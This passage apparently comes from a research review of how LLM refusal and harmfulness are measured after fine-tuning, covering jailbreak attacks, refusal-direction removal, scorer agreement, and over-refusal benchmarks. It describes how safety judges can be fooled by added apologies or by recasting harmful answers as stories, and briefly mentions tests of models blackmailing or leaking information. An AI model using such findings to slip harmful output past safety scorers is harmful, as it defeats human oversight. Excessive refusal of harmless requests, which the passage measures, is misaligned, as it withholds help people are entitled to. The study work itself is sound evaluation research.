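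The reversal happened because the attacks that did most to prevent refusals also tended to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues confirmed this with Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to remove its safety training. Dolphin would answer without an attack, so an attack could change only the quality of its answers. Quality tended to fall most under the attacks that had best prevented refusals in other models.

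These errors are probably larger than the ones phrase lists make after fine-tuning, when researchers usually send the requests unaltered. Dolphin often gave high-quality harmful answers to the requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without an attack on three models. With an attack that involved translation, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, and a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. With no attack, phrase matching counted 19 successes in 150 on the same requests and the judge counted 12, a gap of under five percentage points. However, none of the three models had undergone the kind of later fine-tuning at issue here, and a botched training run can also produce gibberish, so researchers still need to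 check for useless answers.

Scoring usefulness works well for estimating how much damage a model could do. It works less well for measuring whether a model is disposed to be safe, because the score combines willingness with ability. A small model that tries to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong will score low, and fine-tuning that makes a model less competent could make it look safer. The formula also has no term for harm. If a prompt requested an article claiming that vaccines cause autism, a specific and convincing article explaining that they don't could score well, unless the judge treated it as a refusal.

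### Safe answers that do not look like old refusals

OpenAI has since changed its safety training in a way that makes refusal counts harder to interpret. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material. Both ask for the same information, but one sounds more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other with a stock sentence. Yuan and colleagues blamed training that taught such models when to refuse rather than which content was unsafe to produce.

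They proposed to reward the output instead. In the last stage of training, each answer receives

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ is safety, from 0 for a severe violation of the company's policy to 1 for none, and $h$ is helpfulness. A model can earn helpfulness by doing the task or, when that would be unsafe, by offering a constructive alternative. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal is safe but earns little.

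Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that could have either innocent or harmful purposes. On openly malicious requests the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version's safe answers were more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained version's, and more often found the safe-completion version more helpful (53% to 30%). OpenAI was testing its own method and the difference in safety is small, but the results show that a developer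 can train a model to refuse less bluntly without making it more dangerous.

A refusal count could penalise such a model for doing what its developer intended. The size of the penalty depends on the wording, because a safe completion may still contain a refusal. In the paper's example, GPT-5 opens with "Sorry", explains what it will not provide, and then suggests several safe alternatives. A phrase list would correctly count that answer as a refusal.

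The wording of refusals has also changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by their reasons and phrasing. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of 144 such refusals, 72% were the same sentence: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The two Llama 3.1 models had similar templates. Newer models varied their wording more and usually gave an ethical reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0% to 4%.

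Entries such as "I'm sorry" are therefore of little use on newer models from these companies. Other entries still work, since about 90% of refusals across the 16 models directly state that the model will not or cannot do what the user asked. But one refusal from Claude Opus 4.6 begins "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the 37 phrases on the list described above. About 31% of the refusals from Qwen3-8B contain no direct statement of refusal. A phrase list would count these as harmful unless another entry matched by chance, which is more likely in longer answers because they have more room for phrases like "never" or "is not". Li and colleagues did not test any phrase lists, so the size of the error is unknown.

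A phrase list that detects refusals almost perfectly in a parent model that uses one refusal template can fail on the fine-tuned checkpoint if training only changes "I can't" to "I won't".

### Eight scorers on the same answers

The measured rate of harmful answers can vary with the scorer even when the answers stay the same. Wan and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to each of two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a prompt attack that usually failed. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 harmful ones, 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's. When eight scorers were used on the same answers, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

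To compare each scorer with the human labels, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random, at its usual rate. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with the annotator on 92.3% of answers, but κ is only 0.21 because harmful answers were so rare that random labelling would have produced 90.3% agreement.

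| Scorer | κ | Harmful answers missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge, 1–5 rating, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge, yes/no, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| Judge, 0–10 rating, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge, yes/no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

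The phrase list did better than two of the three trained classifiers. Of the 68 answers it flagged, 41 were harmful. Most of its errors made the models look less safe than they were. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger comparison of a phrase list with Llama Guard.

All eight scorers agreed on 928 answers, clearing 918 and flagging 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers. Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and the moderation tool flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge with criteria passed it as parody. Other disagreements came from errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals.

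The choice of scorer could reverse which model looked weaker. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 had the higher rate of harmful answers (4.4% to 1.9%), but with the moderation tool, Llama-3 did (7.7% to 3.5%). The human labels showed no real difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, nearly all of them misinformation. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers as harmful, and 32 of those matched the phrase list as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and six of the eight scorers put the models within a point of each other. The reversal is therefore a reason for caution about small differences between models when the scorers misjudge particular kinds of answers.

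The cutoff on a rating scale also affects the harmfulness rate. For the judge with the 1–5 scale, counting ratings of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels overall. Counting only the top rating, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023, reduced the rate to 1.3%. Their judge had different instructions, so the same correction may not apply to their results, but a "harmfulness rate" based only on top scores can miss a lot of harm.

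All these κ values depend on one person's labels. The annotator wrote the criterion after a pilot round and then kept it fixed. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an attempt to help counted as harmful even if the instructions would not work. For fake news and insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm. Another annotator, or another rule about useless answers, would have produced a figure somewhat different from 48. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a point of reference rather than the truth.

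### Apologies, stories and lists

Classifiers and judges assess the whole answer, but its style can still affect their verdicts. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on answers to 576 prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation. They paired each answer with a copy that began with an added apology and a statement that the model could not respond. The rest of the copy was unchanged, so a harmful answer stayed just as harmful. The judges had to say which version was safer or call it a tie, and a tie was always correct.

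Each judge's score was the percentage of comparisons won by the apologetic copy minus the percentage won by the original, so zero means no preference. GPT-4 Turbo scored 98% in the paper's text but 97% in its results table. GPT-4o scored 83%, and seven other judges scored between 39% and 76%. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2%, while the smaller Command R scored −49%, choosing the version without the apology more often. Both models come from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant worked.

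This test exaggerates the problem because the two answers differ only in the apology. In a more realistic second test, the judges compared answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how often that model then won. The results shifted by 15 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. The shift was about one point with Command R Plus and Mistral Large, and eight points in the other direction with Command R. Swapping the order of the two answers often had a larger effect, up to 29 points.

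None of these figures is an error rate for a refusal test. In most tests after fine-tuning, a judge sees each answer separately, so it might label both versions harmful even if it prefers the apologetic one. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024. Still, a bias towards apologetic answers could make a judge miss models that apologise and then help.

A judge can agree closely with people and still have this bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with human annotators were not reliably the most resistant to such changes. They suggest a possible reason. If 80% of the safe answers in a labelled dataset contained an apology, a judge could agree with people most of the time by looking for apologies.

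Style can also mislead scorers that label one answer at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the harm had stayed the same. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories. The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for Google's ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, an open classifier. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories than originals but raised more false alarms. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four classifiers.

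The HarmBench classifier's increase amounts to only 12 of 50 harmful answers, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a model fine-tuned on fiction may end up telling stories, and the classifier could then miss more of its harmful answers than it missed in the parent model's. Measured harm might fall even though real harm had not. Chouldechova and colleagues warned about this problem, in which a scorer's error rates differ between the two systems being compared.

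In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use results like these to question the discriminant validity of safety judges, meaning whether they measure safety rather than something related to it. A judge that measures safety should give the same verdict when only the apology changes. Because apologies can alter the verdict, they argue that judges may rely on loose correlates of safety, such as whether the model refused. They add that researchers mostly test judges for convergent validity, by checking whether their scores correlate with human ratings. If they are right, judges and phrase lists share a method effect, since both kinds of score depend partly on signs of refusal.

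Their position paper does not measure how much of a judge's verdict comes from such cues, but the cues seem unlikely to account for most of it. On Wan and colleagues' answers, the best judge disagreed with the annotator 17 times and the phrase list 34 times, so the judge was responding to more than the listed phrases. The effect of storytelling is also unrelated to refusing. The experiments support the broader claim that wording influences these scorers, and only some of that influence comes from refusal style.

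### What happens when only the difficult answers are left

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a much harsher assessment, based on 6,642 human-labelled answers (one passage gives the total as 6,442). The answers came from four models, responding to plain requests and to four kinds of attack. The study compared the human labels with the verdicts of four automated safety scorers, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. It used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The scorers' accuracy was often close to 50%. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

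The researchers had people label only the answers that the trained version of the StrongREJECT scorer had flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The labellers judged 1,437 of these 6,642 answers, or 22%, to be harmful. The sample left out the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test, and the scorer had already misjudged many of the harmless answers that remained. The results therefore do not show that half of all safety verdicts are wrong.

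Some attacks also made the answers harder to score correctly. One generated up to 10,000 answers to a request and looked for any that a scorer would flag. Even a scorer with a low false-alarm rate will eventually flag a harmless answer if it is given enough of them. This problem is much smaller in a test that takes one answer per request from a fine-tuned model.

The study matters for fine-tuning because a comparison between two good defences may depend on these difficult answers. It also shows that using several scorers, a common remedy, can fail. For some requests the four scorers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, as Campbell and Fiske would have expected of methods that are too similar. The human labellers used a different rule from StrongREJECT's and counted an answer that tried to help as harmful even if its content was wrong. Some of the disagreement may therefore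 be about whether to measure harm or compliance.

### How much written criteria help

Clear criteria seem to bring judges' scores closer to people's. The best scorer in Wan and colleagues' comparison was the yes/no judge with explicit rules about what did not count. Agreement (κ) was higher with criteria than without, at 0.81 versus 0.76 for yes/no judges and 0.71 versus 0.65 for judges with rating scales. However, the yes/no format was associated with a larger improvement, of about 0.10, and the four prompts differed in other ways too. The best judge's rules also resembled the annotator's in excluding answers that merely discussed the request. A company that defines harm differently might not get the same agreement.

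Li and colleagues got similarly good results by giving GPT-5.5 a detailed codebook. The model had to label each answer by whether it delivered what the user asked for, ignoring any claim in the answer to be refusing or complying. Its labels matched the agreed human labels on 95% of 100 answers (κ = 0.86). This method handles answers that apologise and then comply, but it doesn't fully account for harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for malicious code claims that it cannot write code, then outlines the steps a malicious developer might take. Under the codebook, this counts as non-compliance because the user did not get the code.

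Even good written criteria have limits. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 LLM judges seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they already tended to apply. A medical company that wants its fine-tuned model to discuss lethal doses with doctors may struggle to find a judge that will rate such answers as safe.

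Rewording a judge's prompt can also change the measured rate of harmful answers, even when the definition of harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of one judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to the same answers from six models. The measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Much of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by less than six points in every other category, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was best, but the ratings seem to vary most where people would also disagree about what is harmful.

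DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest almost regardless of the wording, while models in the middle of the ranking often changed places.

Large changes within a model also show up whichever scorer is used. Besides the weak attack, Wan and colleagues tested an intervention that removes a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. It is not fine-tuning, but it stops most refusals, as the worst fine-tuning runs do. On every scorer, the rate of harmful answers was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than with the weak attack. With the intervention, the phrase list counted 83.1% of Llama-3's answers as harmful, and Llama Guard counted 96.3%. At least 13% of the answers must therefore have contained a listed phrase even though Llama Guard rated them unsafe.

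Nobody labelled those answers by hand, but a phrase list, three harm classifiers and four judge prompts all gave the same result, which a loss of apologies alone is unlikely to explain. A fine-tuning run that raises the phrase-based attack success rate from 5% to 80% has very probably made the model more harmful, but a rise from 5% to 10% could come entirely from the way answers are scored.

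## Do safety benchmarks agree about which models refuse well?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers have published many that test refusal. If these all measure the same tendency, they should rank models in roughly the same order, even though they use different requests and scorers. Several groups checked this in 2026 with methods from psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. They compared finished models, mostly from different developers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how fine-tuning changes a model.

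### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their developers wanted to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then asked whether benchmarks for the same concept agree, and whether they agree more with one another than with benchmarks for other concepts, which are two of the questions behind the MTMM matrix. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely outscored typical ones and four because formatting problems distorted the rankings.

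They mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Model rankings agreed fairly consistently across capability benchmarks, such as those for knowledge and reasoning. They agreed much less across safety benchmarks for the same concept, where the average correlation (ρ) was 0.29 lower. Correlations among the refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Choosing a different refusal benchmark could therefore reverse which of two models ranks higher.

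Refusal may have several parts that don't rise and fall together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Their set-up may also have weakened the agreement between benchmarks. They cut answers on refusal benchmarks at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, so the scored text included the opening, where an apology usually comes, but perhaps not any help that followed.

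They also analysed the results item by item, and there the refusal benchmarks did better. This analysis uses item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each request as an exam question. The chance that model $m$ passes item $i$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's level of the trait and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. A model passes half the time when the two are equal, and 88% of the time when its trait is two units above the difficulty.

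For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait per model and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the results and used each version to predict them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. ΔAUC is the increase in AUC from using separate traits, so a value near zero means that one trait predicts the results about as well as two.

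The average ΔAUC was 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, not much more than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Across safety concepts generally, pairs within the same concept averaged 0.032, so the refusal benchmarks measure a shared trait more consistently than their model rankings suggest. ΔAUC and the rankings may differ because AUC also depends on predicting which requests are difficult, which both versions of the formula can learn. ΔAUC can therefore be small even when two benchmarks rank the models somewhat differently.

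The relation between refusal and over-refusal was clearer. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which reward answering harmless requests, with an average ρ of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, so newer models may be better at refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. This pair of concepts also had the highest ΔAUC, at 0.062.

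### Format and concept

Campbell and Fiske's third criterion is that a shared trait should matter more than a shared method. Desai and colleagues also tested something close to this on benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and free answers scored by a language model. They call the last format "LLM-judge", and it includes trained classifiers as well as general models.

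A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues compared model-scored benchmarks with all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Benchmarks therefore seem to agree because of how researchers score them, not because of what they test.

In this sample, though, format and concept overlap almost completely, because only the refusal benchmarks were scored by a model, and all of them were except a multiple-choice test from a collection called SG-Bench. The comparison also puts reasoning and comprehension in the same format group but counts them as different concepts. Capability rankings usually agree with one another anyway, so this grouping alone would make format look like the better predictor of agreement.

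SG-Bench's multiple-choice test is the only one that measures refusal in a format other than free text. Its rankings clustered with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks and correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests. Picking an answer from a list may draw on different abilities from refusing in free text. These results are consistent with test format having a large effect on rankings, but a single benchmark can't show how much of an ordinary refusal score comes from the scorer.

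Changing the judge mattered much less. When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a Llama model instead of a Qwen model, none of their main statistics moved by more than 0.06. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also compared a Llama judge with a Qwen judge. Their over-refusal scores correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance scores correlated at only 0.356 on borderline answers.

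Judges can evidently agree on whether a model refused but disagree on whether its answer was harmful. This disagreement limits how well any refusal rate could correlate with measured harm. If a harm score's true reliability were 0.356, we would not expect any other measure to correlate with it above $\sqrt{0.356}$, or about 0.60, even one that tracked actual harm perfectly.

### A scale of strictness

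Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used fewer benchmarks but many more models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, and 134 models had complete enough scores for the main analysis. Their formula also lets items differ in how sharply they separate models with more of a trait from those with less. They estimated each model's trait on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the eight scores.

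One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The names in the last column come from the paper.

| Benchmark | What a model scores well for | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Judge | Refusal strictness |
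| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

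HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89, although the two benchmarks use different requests and different scorers. This is the best evidence of convergent validity among ordinary refusal tests. Both benchmarks correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests responses to harmless requests (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which is why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the term "strictness".

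However, five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and those five fell under three factors. Do-Not-Answer shared a factor with TruthfulQA, and that factor had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). A team that used only Do-Not-Answer would learn little about how its model compares with others on HarmBench.

AdvBench grouped with Health-ORSC on one factor. The paper interprets this factor as contextual harm, but these are also the only two benchmarks in the set that use string matching, so the factor could partly reflect the scoring method. Li and colleagues found that models from different companies refuse in different words. A phrase list would give a low score on both benchmarks to any model that avoids the listed phrases. Rescoring AdvBench with a judge would test this explanation. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, the original separation would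 have come mostly from the scoring. The factor does correlate at 0.65 with strictness, so string matching seems to pick up a good part of the same tendency.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts. They can't decide firmly between two factors and three, but their tests clearly rejected a single factor for safety as a whole.

### One trait or two?

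The two studies seem to contradict each other. Desai and colleagues find that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits more than any other pair of concepts, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put them at opposite ends of one scale.

Much of the conflict may come from the formulas. Desai and colleagues used one in which a higher trait always raises the chance of passing. This is a problem when passing means refusing on one benchmark and answering on the other. Suppose a strict model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 30% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 30% and answers 90%. The strict model needs the higher trait on the first benchmark and the lower trait on the second. A single shared trait has to compromise by rating the two models the same, so separate traits predict far better.

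Counting refusals on both lists reverses the direction of one score without changing how the models behave. The strict model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 70% of the harmless ones, and the lenient model refuses 30% and 10%. A single trait fits these four numbers exactly, with the strict model 3.04 log-odds units above the lenient one and harmful requests 1.35 units easier to refuse than harmless ones.

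Desai and colleagues' shared-trait formula cannot represent an inverse relation, so they reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, as they explain in a footnote. They mention no such reversal for refusal and over-refusal, either there or in the appendix that sets out the formulas. If they reversed neither set of scores, the pair's ΔAUC of 0.062 would be large even if a single tendency produced both, so it can't be used to tell whether there is one trait or two. They have released their data, so anyone could reverse one set of scores and repeat the analysis. Factor analysis avoids the problem because a benchmark can count negatively towards a factor.

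Rank correlations can also be negative, so they are a better guide here, and they point to something in between. Suppose that both scores count refusals, that each has a variance of 1, and that they correlate at $r$. Their combined variance then divides into a part in which they move together, which is strictness, and a part in which they move apart. The second part could be called discernment, meaning a tendency to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The shares are

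$$\text{strictness} = \frac{1+r}{2}, \qquad \text{discernment} = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

With the average correlation from Desai and colleagues, $r$ is 0.42, so strictness accounts for 71% of the variation between models and discernment for 29%. With the correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, discernment accounts for only about 12% to 17%. Some of that is noise, so the figures are rough, but in both datasets, models differ more in strictness than in discernment.

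A refusal rate on harmful requests mixes the two, since an increase in either raises it. Strictness is different from refusal style, however, because a very strict model may actually withhold harmful help, along with a lot of harmless help.

### Equally strict models from different developers

Even without the copyright requests, Stewart and colleagues found that two scales predicted HarmBench results slightly better than one, but a better single scale might have narrowed the gap. The single scale they used had the same type of formula as the worst of the three single-scale versions on the full benchmark, which had a log-loss of 0.470 against 0.322 for the best. They chose it because it is a special case of the two-scale model, which isolates the effect of adding a scale.

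Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning. If a general tendency to refuse alone determined the results, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated tendency and compared pass rates within each band. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect and flagged a difference only if it exceeded the largest difference on any item in nearly all of those sets.

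They flagged 13 of the 398 items, or 17 with an alternative method. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and copyright requests, only one or two items were still flagged. They flagged no items when comparing open and closed models, even though closed models passed 78% of items and open models passed 51%.

The drop from 13 flags to one suggests that the developers' models differed mainly in which types of request they refused. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate scales come from the same items that the test examines, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the developers. Even 13 items are only about 3% of the benchmark, so a HarmBench score seems usable for a crude ranking, though it is less suitable for explaining why one model scored a few points above another.

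### From chat answers to harmful tasks

The best evidence that refusal reflects more than wording comes from comparing it with behaviour in tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One of these, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful jobs with several steps. A grader records what fraction of each job the model completes, and the safety score is one minus the average fraction. They compared these scores with the same models' safety on 50 StrongREJECT requests, each inserted into three jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

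A model's general knowledge could affect its scores on both tests for reasons unrelated to safety. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests could predict, then correlated what remained. The correlation across 19 models was +0.72. In multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) terms, this is one trait measured by two quite different methods. The result suggests that models that refuse to give harmful help in a chat also tend not to complete harmful tasks.

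The estimated correlation is very uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, or from a weak relation to a nearly perfect one. Two further models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been +0.46 and its interval would have included zero. Both tests also used OpenAI models as graders. Wang and colleagues call the result convergent evidence about harmful compliance, not about general safety.

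AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score (0.89) among the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks, but it was also one of the least knowledgeable, so it may have failed to finish some tasks. As a check, Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge how often each model refused during the same tasks. That refusal rate correlated at 0.69 with the AgentHarm safety score, so models that refused more also tended to do less of the harmful work in these tasks. Using the refusal rate in place of the safety score only reduced the main correlation from 0.72 to 0.67.

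The audit also tested whether models refused plainly harmful requests from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs such requests with harmless lookalikes. Researchers usually run a similar test after fine-tuning. Refusal rates on these requests had a weaker correlation with AgentHarm safety, only +0.24 across 17 models, but every model refused between 83% and 100% of them, which left little variation to correlate. AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with how readily models answered the harmless lookalikes (+0.01). If that holds up with more models, a general readiness to refuse would not explain safe behaviour in tasks.

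The same audit shows why small comparisons can be unreliable. Across seven models, those that scored higher on AgentHarm safety seemed to be worse at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A fine-tuning study that correlates two measures across a handful of checkpoints could find a similarly misleading correlation.

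### Why differences between models need not match changes within one

Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, a relation that holds across language models can be reversed within a single model.

The next table uses invented numbers for three models before and after fine-tuning on short, direct answers.

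| | Refusal rate, before | Refusal rate, after | Harmful tasks left undone, before | Harmful tasks left undone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 49% |

Across models before fine-tuning, each extra point of refusal goes with about 1.1 extra points of task safety. At that rate, Model A's 40-point fall in refusals would come with a fall of about 45 points in task safety, but its task safety falls by two points. Real models could behave this way if developers who train hard for refusals also train hard for safe tool use. Refusal rates and task safety would then be correlated across models, even though fine-tuning on chat answers might affect only one of them.

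Evidence from different models can also make a measure look worse than it is. Developers teach their models different ways of refusing, which weakens the agreement between a phrase list and other measures. A fine-tuned checkpoint may keep most of its parent's phrases, so a phrase list could be decent at measuring how much one Llama model has changed even if it is poor at comparing Llama with Claude.

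The correlation between knowledge and safety varied between developers in data from Wang and colleagues, who measured safety in fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak information. The correlation was −0.16 across 40 models, but +0.59 among eight OpenAI models, +0.71 among five from Anthropic and −0.90 among five Qwen models. These groups are tiny and the models in them aren't fine-tuned versions of one another, so the exact values mean little. Still, the overall correlation would have been a poor estimate for any of the three families.

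Without fine-tuning the models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed them to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench request. The models' estimated positions on the strictness scale rose by a median of 1.69 units. An increase of that size would take a model from refusing a typical request half the time to refusing it about 84% of the time. Because the models' parameters had not changed, a position on the scale describes a model under particular instructions, whereas a safe disposition is supposed to hold across settings.

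They also suggest using short versions of their tests to monitor checkpoints during training. About ten well-chosen requests reproduced the HarmBench ranking of models with a correlation above 0.9. But they chose those requests to separate existing models, and did not test whether the same ten would reveal the effects of fine-tuning.

### The missing experiment

Filling in an MTMM matrix for many fine-tuned checkpoints would test this directly. No published study appears to have done this, although several have done parts of it.

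Lee and colleagues compared refusal patterns with Llama Guard on harmful requests and also measured how often their models complied with harmless requests from XSTest. *Safety Offset Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, reports a refusal-based success rate and a harm rating for checkpoints on three benchmarks, all of them about harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tests a method for reducing over-refusal. It scored responses to harmless requests with a keyword filter and two GPT judges, and responses to harmful ones with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool. It used no scorer on both kinds of request, so its results can't show whether scores agree because they share a method.

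Vishnubhotla and colleagues came closest to correlating two methods across checkpoints. They fine-tuned several models on Alpaca, and after each pass through the data they measured harm with Llama Guard and compliance with SORRY-Bench's own scorer. Compliance was generally higher than harm, so some answers were safe even though the model no longer refused. The two scores correlated more strongly in larger models, perhaps because smaller models' less coherent answers were harder to score correctly. But both scores were based on the same chat answers, so their agreement does not show whether a checkpoint that refuses less in a chat would also carry out more of a harmful task.

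## Do models refuse because a request is harmful or because it sounds harmful?

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful ones. A model that refused any request containing a word like "bomb" might do nearly as well, because test requests tend to name the danger openly. Neither score would show that the model is disposed to avoid harm. Evaluators therefore also send harmless requests that sound harmful and count how many the model refuses. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this tests discriminant validity. If a model refuses requests because they are harmful, it should refuse far fewer harmless requests than harmful ones, even when both contain the same alarming words.

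### Harmless lookalikes

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe requests of this kind by hand for *XSTest*. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some apply a violent verb to a harmless target, and others ask about video games or historical events. The researchers also made small edits to create 200 clearly unsafe counterparts, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

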